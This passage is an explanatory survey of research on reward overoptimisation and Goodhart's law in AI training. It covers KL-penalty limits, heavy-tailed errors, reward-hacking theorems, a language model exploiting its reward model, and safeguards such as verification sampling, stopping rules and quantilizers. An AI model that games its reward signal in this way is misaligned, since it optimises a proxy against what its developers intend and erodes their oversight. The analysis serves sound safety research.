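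A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied answers. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but a model with 2.8 billion was severely over-optimised at a similar KL divergence.

The shape of the curve seems to hold more generally than its coefficients. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

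Other researchers have looked for ways to delay or detect the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models, which helps because they don't all make the same mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that exploitative answers lie unusually far from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representation. This distance could provide a warning without a gold score. However, GPT-4 had identified the exploitative answers by looking for common patterns, so the test is weaker evidence that the method would detect new kinds of exploitation. *Whether or Where?* (2026) looks for warning signs in the highest scores, but still calls for independent checks against the truth before deployment.

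### A limit based on the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to a rule that a designer could apply without gold scores. They ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $m$ comparisons and with a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

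$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pm)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. The comparisons can tell the designer only about answers that appeared in them, which is why a larger KL budget eventually stops helping. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of roughly $\log(pm)$ nats.

Because of the logarithm, once data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons $m$ to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion (with $p$ close to 1). In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. When the labels had no noise, the peak gold score grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log m}$, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest reward model, though, $\log m$ fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992).

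These results are good evidence of how high the peak is, but weaker evidence that the rule finds it, because Aouad and colleagues located each peak by looking at the gold score. The rule also depends on $p$, which nobody knows for a real set of prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is about 10 nats if $p$ is 0.1 and about 6 if it is 0.001.

### Value plus error

The curves describe the decline without explaining it. To see what might cause it, write the metric as the intended value plus an error, $M = V + E$. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

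$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

When the intended value and the error in the score have equal variances, a candidate's intended value is on average half its score. Candidates that score 4 have an average intended value of 2, and those that score 8 have an average of 4, so selecting harder still helps. Gao and colleagues note that this effect, regressional Goodhart, can't produce the peak in their data. They think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, where optimised answers leave the range in which the reward model was accurate.

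Alternatively, extreme errors may be more common than in a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose $V$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $E$ exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1.

| Candidates kept | Share of all candidates | Average intended value |
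| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Those that score above 3 | about 10% | 1.3 |
| Those that score above 10 | about 0.1% | 0.31 |
| Those that score above 100 | about 0.0001% | 0.03 |

One candidate in a thousand has an error above 10, but practically none has an intended value above 10, so scores above 10 come almost entirely from error. Selecting candidates with moderately high scores helps, but selecting those with extremely high scores is hardly better than choosing at random.

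### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy tails can also make a KL penalty fail. If the metric is heavy-tailed under the starting model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

These policies behave normally nearly all the time and very rarely produce an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the metric exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ under the starting model. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average and costs 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 0.001% also adds about 15, but costs only 0.0003 nats. Yet 99.999% of answers are of the same quality as before. With a normally distributed metric, 0.0003 nats could buy at most 0.024 standard deviations.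 (The chi-squared divergence used for the traffic and insulin controllers would catch both policies, at about 100,000 and 100 million.)

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average intended value grow without limit.

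They next looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. On ordinary text generated by a chatbot, the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal, though the results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so it had to create heavy tails artificially to study them.

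Reward models with light tails and independent errors shouldn't over-optimise, but Gao's did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that value and error aren't independent. In one of their examples, $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Excellent candidates are scored exactly, but more than 99% of the scores above 4 go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. Both tails are light, yet the average intended value falls from about 0.74 for scores above 1 to about 0.32 for scores above 4, and no cutoff, however high, raises it above 1.

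The legal experiment also shows that light tails aren't enough to keep a metric in line with its goal. The formula capped every term at 3, so the metric could never exceed 6 and extreme scores were impossible. The metric still failed because the formula left out the answer.

### From useless to harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies what happens as a designer keeps only the top scorers and shrinks the fraction kept.

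| Regime | Effect of selecting harder | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | The intended value stops improving | Value between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | The intended value falls | Value between 0 and 1, power-law error |
| Infinite | The intended value falls without limit | Power-law error with the heaviest tail for the worst candidates |

In the strong example, the value falls only to the average of an unselected candidate, so the gap is large but there is no average loss relative to that baseline. The infinite case arises only when the error depends on the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign regime, in which the metric stops correlating with the value among top scorers but the value keeps rising. This regime includes normally distributed value and error when the value varies more than the error, even if the two are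 correlated.

A high overall correlation $\rho$ between metric and value does little to distinguish these regimes. For a bounded value with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against keeping a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$. With $\rho = 0.99$ that is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal distributions and the same correlation of 0.99, their formula gives a limit of about one in 50 billion, and the value keeps rising even when selection is stricter than that. When the value and the error both have power-law tails, the harm can begin at a much smaller fraction than the 14% limit for bounded values.

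El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer what they have already been shown. The metric underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric's correlation with the true goal was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

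In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell whether further optimisation will help or harm. A trained system always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, because their aim is hard to write down and training is imperfect. The effect of further optimisation depends on the tail of the error $M - V$, the difference between the metric and the goal, and that tail is unknown because nobody can calculate $V$. Maier and colleagues add that general-purpose AI systems have many neglected aims along which the error could grow, which makes the strong regime, where further optimisation does harm, a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation and warn that, without one, developers could eventually lose control of such systems.

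The first part of the argument is sound if "in advance" means using only the metric and ordinary examples. Two metrics can match on every answer people have checked and still differ on extreme answers. The calculation with $\rho = 0.99$ shows how much can depend on that difference.

The claim about the default outcome is weaker, because Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and the reward models tested so far look light-tailed. The usual outcome is therefore uncertain, though strong optimisation may still be unsafe, since dependent errors can do harm without heavy tails.

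However, a designer may not need to know the exact breaking point. It is enough to stop safely before it, and the chi-squared bound certifies a safe region if the designer can estimate the correlation under ordinary behaviour. Maier and colleagues themselves suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, but this also requires some knowledge of where the danger begins, because otherwise no particular limit could be justified.

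People can't write down a formula for $V$, but they can also judge answers during training by comparing samples at regular intervals. If quality starts to fall, they can return to an earlier version of the model, as they could have done in the summarisation experiment. They therefore detect the peak in quality shortly after the model has passed it, which is usually soon enough for summaries because the developer can discard bad ones. This method is much less useful if a single extreme action can do lasting harm, or if the judges prefer the worse answers.

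## Why the gap is hard to bound in general

If one bad result could do lasting harm, a designer can't wait for people to notice a decline and would want to know the largest possible gap between the metric and the goal before the search begins. Five arguments suggest that nobody can calculate that gap from the metric and ordinary test results. Each makes different assumptions, and some prove less than they appear to.

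### Rare loopholes and random checks

Suppose that one candidate in a million is a loophole. A designer who checks $n$ candidates at random meets at least one loophole with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

If one candidate in a million is a loophole, 10,000 random checks have about a 1% chance of finding one. If they find none, the designer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 candidates in 10,000 are loopholes, which is still 300 times the real share. An optimiser that tries a million candidates at random has about a 63% chance of finding a loophole, and it will select the loophole if nothing else scores as high.

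A directed search may need far fewer trials. Suppose each candidate has 20 on/off features and only one of the $2^{20}$ combinations (about a million) is a loophole. If each correct feature raises the score a little, an optimiser can flip one feature at a time, keep the improvements and reach the loophole in at most 20 flips. Sims's towers were easy to find for a similar reason, since every extra metre of height raised the score. If the score rises only when all 20 features are right, directed search has no such advantage.

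The calculation treats candidates as unrelated. If similar candidates have similar errors, checking one also gives the approximate error of those near it. When a single number between 0 and 1 describes each candidate and the error barely changes over a distance of 0.1, about ten checks are enough. With 20 such numbers, the same spacing requires $10^{20}$ checks, so this helps only when a few numbers describe each candidate.

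A designer can run the optimiser first and inspect the winner, which can replace a million random checks. Krčah found the flipping poles this way. The method works when trying the winner is harmless and people can recognise a bad one. However, it gives no bound on the gap in advance, and it has to be repeated after every patch because the next search may find a different loophole.

### Why a different ranking nearly always contains a reversal

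*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that a metric usually cannot be cruder than the intended value without sometimes contradicting it. If a set of policies contains an open subset, a proxy reward that never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies must rank them all exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

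The proof is easiest to understand geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction in which value rises fastest. If the arrows for the metric and the intended value point in different directions, then, as in the proof for simulators, an open set contains a short step that raises the metric and lowers the intended value. The policies at the two ends of that step form a reversal.

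Suppose, for example, that a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner, but the metric counts only the attic and bedroom. The robot's policy is its probability of cleaning each room. If the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), the metric rises from 1.0 to 1.1 while the intended value falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has only eight policies, and the reversal disappears. A policy that scores higher on the metric cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, and cleaning the kitchen can make up for at most one room. But if the metric counts only the attic, a reversal occurs even among these eight policies, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues use this example to show that a metric can safely omit details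 only if together they are worth no more than any single detail it includes.

Their paper also proves that a finite list of policies allows a different proxy that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two. The proof treats the true reward as a vector and rotates it gradually until it points the opposite way. Two policies can't swap ranks without first being tied, so the designer can stop at the first tie.

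*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this result in 2026. The original theorem required only that the set contain two policies with different frequencies, but the points must also not all lie on one straight line. If they do, all the ties happen at the same moment, which makes all the policies equal. A set of two policies always has this problem, because any two points lie on a line. The correction is minor, since most larger sets meet the condition.

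The exception is of limited use because it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The designer's own metric may not be a suitable proxy, and checking would require knowing the true reward.

Like its counterpart for simulators, the theorem covers even tiny reversals, so it gives little information about the size of the gap. In the household example, the best score on the metric is 2, and every policy that reaches it cleans both counted rooms, so the gap is at most the value of one clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It even covers a reversal in which some complicated behaviour has a low metric score and a very high intended value, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. An optimiser is unlikely to find that behaviour while maximising the metric, so the reversal does little harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work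 could ignore small differences or weight each reversal by the chance of encountering it in training.

### Attributes that the metric leaves out

Any argument about the size of the damage depends on an assumption about how the aims compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but that limited resources prevent them from all increasing together. The person gives a robot a metric that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot optimises it as far as possible.

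Suppose that there are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 10,$$

and that the metric is $x$ alone.

| $x$ (the metric) | $y$ | $U$ (the intended value) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at (1, 9) first does what the person wants. It reaches the best possible state halfway through the table, then undoes all the improvement and continues to make things worse. Near the end, every tenfold reduction in $y$ lowers $U$ by another 2.3, while $x$ hardly changes. The intended value therefore has no lower limit.

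Fully optimising any incomplete metric pushes utility below any given level, whichever algorithm the robot uses, if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the first condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete metric and a route to its maximum along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

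When the first condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from giving it a little more of the shared resource. In the example, the sensitivity of $x$ is $1/x$, so at (9, 1) another unit of $x$ adds about a ninth as much utility as another unit of $y$. The condition is guaranteed if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, and the resource needed for another unit of any attribute never gets close to zero.

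Without diminishing returns, leaving out an attribute can be harmless. If $U = 2x + y$ with the same resources, maximising $x$ also maximises $U$. A lower bound on the omitted attribute also limits the damage. If $y$ can't fall below 1, $U$ in the first example ends at 2.20 instead of falling without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example of a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the metric counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, fully optimising it gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the others, for a total of 14.1. The gap is 5.9, a real but limited loss.

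The most serious objection is that people rarely set a metric once and never change it. In the model, regular updates can remove the problem. At (9, 1), the person can tell the robot to maximise $y$ instead, and stop it when the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at the optimum. With more attributes, the person names the most sensitive ones at each step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps raise utility as long as the robot reduces omitted attributes only to increase the ones in the metric. If it can destroy resources, the worst case is so bad that switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

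Another remedy is to make the robot keep constant the attributes that the metric omits. Any increase in a suitable metric then raises utility by the same amount. Combining this with updates to the metric leads to the optimum, but both remedies require knowledge that the original designer lacked. The person updating the metric must know which attributes currently matter most and react before the robot has moved too far, and the robot must be able to identify the omitted attributes to keep them constant.

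### How many bits a safe objective needs

A designer could try to write an objective that leaves nothing out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information this would take. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective, which scores outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. The true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

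Their bound depends on three numbers. The safety threshold $t$ is the average true reward below which they call the result catastrophic. The uninformed level $u$ describes what happens if the agent optimises an objective unrelated to what people want (it is the average true reward plus half a standard deviation). The attainability $p$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome can bring it about, taken for the most attainable outcome. To reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least

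$$\frac{1}{p}\left[t\log_2\frac{t}{u} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-u}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward.

With $t = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the bracket is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues give a simple case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent picks the outcome that the objective ranks highest in that group. Since any group could be the attainable one, the objective must rank a safe outcome first in a large enough share of them. This takes about 2.33 bits per group on average.

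This requirement comes to about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel, which is not large by the standards of machine learning. If people supply the information by choosing between pairs of answers, they would need to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each choice carries at most one bit. That is about eight times the largest data set in the experiments of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, so collecting it would be expensive but possible. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if outcomes are much less attainable. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the bound is about 290 gigabytes.

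Marklund and colleagues argue that the numbers are much larger in practice. They consider a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need a list of millions or billions of them. This estimate seems too high, because by their own analysis the bracket grows with the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify one, however long its full description.

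The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one outcome is good would then give no information about any other, even one that differs only by a single line in a log file. Human preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who wants a power grid to stay on doesn't need to judge every possible log of a working grid separately.

A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, but rewards are still independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ now describes reaching any outcome in the cell. If the easiest cell to reach is broad, such as "the grid stays on", and a capable agent can reach it 90% of the time, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits.

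Marklund and colleagues expect generalisation to help much less. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, which would make a cell no easier to reach than a single outcome. That may hold for narrow cells but is unlikely for broad ones, since an agent that can't produce one log file can usually produce another. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that fixed objectives are hard to specify, but only to the extent that safe outcomes have little in common.

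A weaker optimiser needs less information. Marklund and colleagues define an uninformed policy as one chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. A robot with a random controller, for example, would probably fall over. They penalise the agent for departing from the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any positive limit on the number of bits, however small, some objective within that limit, combined with some penalty strength, does better on average than those policies. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a crude objective can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard, but it doesn't identify which objective or penalty strength to use.

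### Worlds that look the same

More information doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. The simulated hand that hovered between an object and the camera looked to the judges as if it was holding the object, and any number of similar pictures would have left them just as convinced.

In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) proves a theorem about this problem. The learner sees a metric by default and can use extra resources to get two kinds of evidence. An audit reveals a hidden fact during the task, such as a sensor reading before a robot opens a door. A verification reveals the task's actual success afterwards, as a value $Y$ between 0 and 1.

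Now imagine two worlds in which every policy produces the same metric scores, observations and audit results with the same probabilities, but success in one is failure in the other. A policy's average values in the two worlds then add up to at most 1:

$$V_1(\pi) + V_2(\pi) \le 1.$$

Any policy the learner chooses has a value of at most 0.5 in at least one of the two worlds. If the best policy in each world has value $V^*$, the gap in that world is at least $V^* - 0.5$. For example, if $V^* = 0.9$, the best policy for the first world has a gap of at least 0.8 in the second, and a policy that hedges equally has a gap of at least 0.4 in both. A learner that does no verification can't know which world it is in, even after unlimited audits. In at least one of the two worlds, its gap is therefore $V^* - 0.5$ or more at least half the time.

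Exactly opposite worlds are an extreme case, and people usually know roughly which way success lies. Wang accepts this, noting that verification is unnecessary when the observations already identify the outcome. But a second theorem shows that milder differences cause trouble too. It limits the learner to policies close to a reference policy, as Laidlaw's bound for traffic and insulin control does. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the metric's error under the reference policy, and let $C$ be the largest chi-squared divergence that the designer allows. The policy with the highest metric score then falls short of the best allowed policy by at most

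$$2\sigma\sqrt{C}.$$

Without verification, nobody can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. As long as $\sigma\sqrt{1+C}$ is at most 0.5, there are two worlds that no measurement separates and two allowed policies such that any learner choosing between them has, in one of the worlds, an expected shortfall of at least

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{C}}{2\sqrt{2}}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $C = 4$, the upper limit is 0.4 and the unavoidable loss is about 0.07. The two formulas always differ by a factor of about 5.7. A better analysis could therefore lower the upper limit, but not to zero.

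Checking real outcomes removes the obstacle, and the learner may not need to check many. Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Accuracy fell from 82% to 32% when training used the reward model alone. Verifying 5% of the answers raised it to 98%, the same as verifying all of them. The training reward for each answer was

$$\Psi = g + \frac{A}{0.05}\,(Y - g),$$

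where $g$ is a model's prediction of success, $Y$ is the real result, and $A$ is 1 if the answer happened to be verified and 0 otherwise. Each verified error counts 20 times, which makes up for the 19 in 20 answers that nobody checks. If the model predicts success for a kind of answer that is always wrong, the average reward is $1 + (0 - 1) = 0$, as it should be.

Arithmetic is a favourable case because a computer can check an answer at once. No such check is available when the harm appears years later or when nobody can tell whether the task succeeded. Checking a 5% sample will also usually miss a loophole that appears in one answer in a million, so the correction is right on average but may come only after the damage.

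### Stopping early when the angle is known

A designer who knows more than the five arguments assume may still be able to bound the gap. For example, it helps to know how far the metric's direction is from that of the intended value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures this as an angle, after removing the parts of both rewards that no policy can affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite order.

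The same picture explains why the intended value can rise before it falls. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never act at random. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the metric's arrow. If the angle between this arrow and the intended value's arrow is below 90°, the intended value rises too. When training reaches a wall of the solid, it slides along the wall in the direction that still raises the metric, which may lower the intended value.

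Let $\phi$ be the angle between the current direction of training and the metric's arrow. If the intended value's arrow is at most $\theta$ away from the metric's, its angle to the direction of training is at most $\phi + \theta$. The intended value can't fall while this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as

$$\cos\phi \ge \sin\theta.$$

The designer can observe the left side because it is the metric's gain per unit of distance divided by the largest possible gain. The rule is to stop when this ratio falls below $\sin\theta$.

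Suppose that training reaches a boundary and turns to an angle $\phi$ of 70° from the metric's direction, so $\cos\phi$ is 0.34. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the metric's direction and the intended value's. A designer who knows that $\theta$ is at most 15° can continue, because $\sin 15^\circ$ is 0.26, which is less than 0.34. A designer who knows only that $\theta$ is at most 30° has to stop, because $\sin 30^\circ$ is 0.5. If the designer assumes a limit of 15° but the real angle is 40°, training may continue at up to 110° from the intended value's direction, and any angle above 90° reduces the intended value.

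Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the intended value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This rate is weak evidence of how often real metrics fail, because designers don't choose their metrics at random. The gap can also be large in cases where the intended value never falls.

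The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could begin to fall. It lost less when the angle was small. If the rewards have unit length and the angle is exactly $\theta$, the remaining gap is at most the diameter of the solid minus $\cos\theta$ times the straight-line distance covered in training. This bound can be loose if training stops soon after it starts.

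Like the correlation in Laidlaw's bound, the angle compares the metric with the true goal, which nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. The designer will stop optimising too soon if the estimate is too high, while an estimate that is too low can do as much harm as having no stopping rule.

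### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer needs a source of candidates that the designer trusts, but no estimate of the metric's error. Jessica Taylor proposed it in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of candidates, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the candidates by the metric and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their original weights.

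The guarantee takes one line to prove. Every candidate in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. If each candidate $x$ has a hidden cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, the expected cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The designer doesn't need to know what the harms are or which candidates cause them. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee.

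In the earlier example of 501 delivery robots, with 100 of each type from A to E and one F, the top 10% by metres driven is about 50 robots: F and 49 of type E. A robot picked at random from this group delivers 4.9 parcels on average, compared with 3.0 for one picked from all 501 and none for F, which has the highest score. The chance of picking F rises from 0.2% to 2%, the largest increase that picking from the top 10% allows. If a loophole makes up one candidate in a million, a random choice from the top 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking it, while an optimiser that searches every candidate may be certain to choose it.

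This limit is stricter than a limit on KL divergence, which still allows a policy to make a one-in-a-billion answer ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can make that answer at most ten times as likely.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the base candidates are loopholes and they all score above everything else, choosing from the top 5% always picks a loophole. The bound on the chance of picking one is then 100%, which gives no protection. A rare but enormous harm under the base distribution may also be unacceptable when it becomes ten times as likely.

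MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. When a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row, the factors by which it raises the probability of each choice can multiply. With $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of three choices can become $10^3$ times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of six can become $10^6$ times as likely. Applying the rule once to a whole plan limits the factor to ten, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over complete plans.
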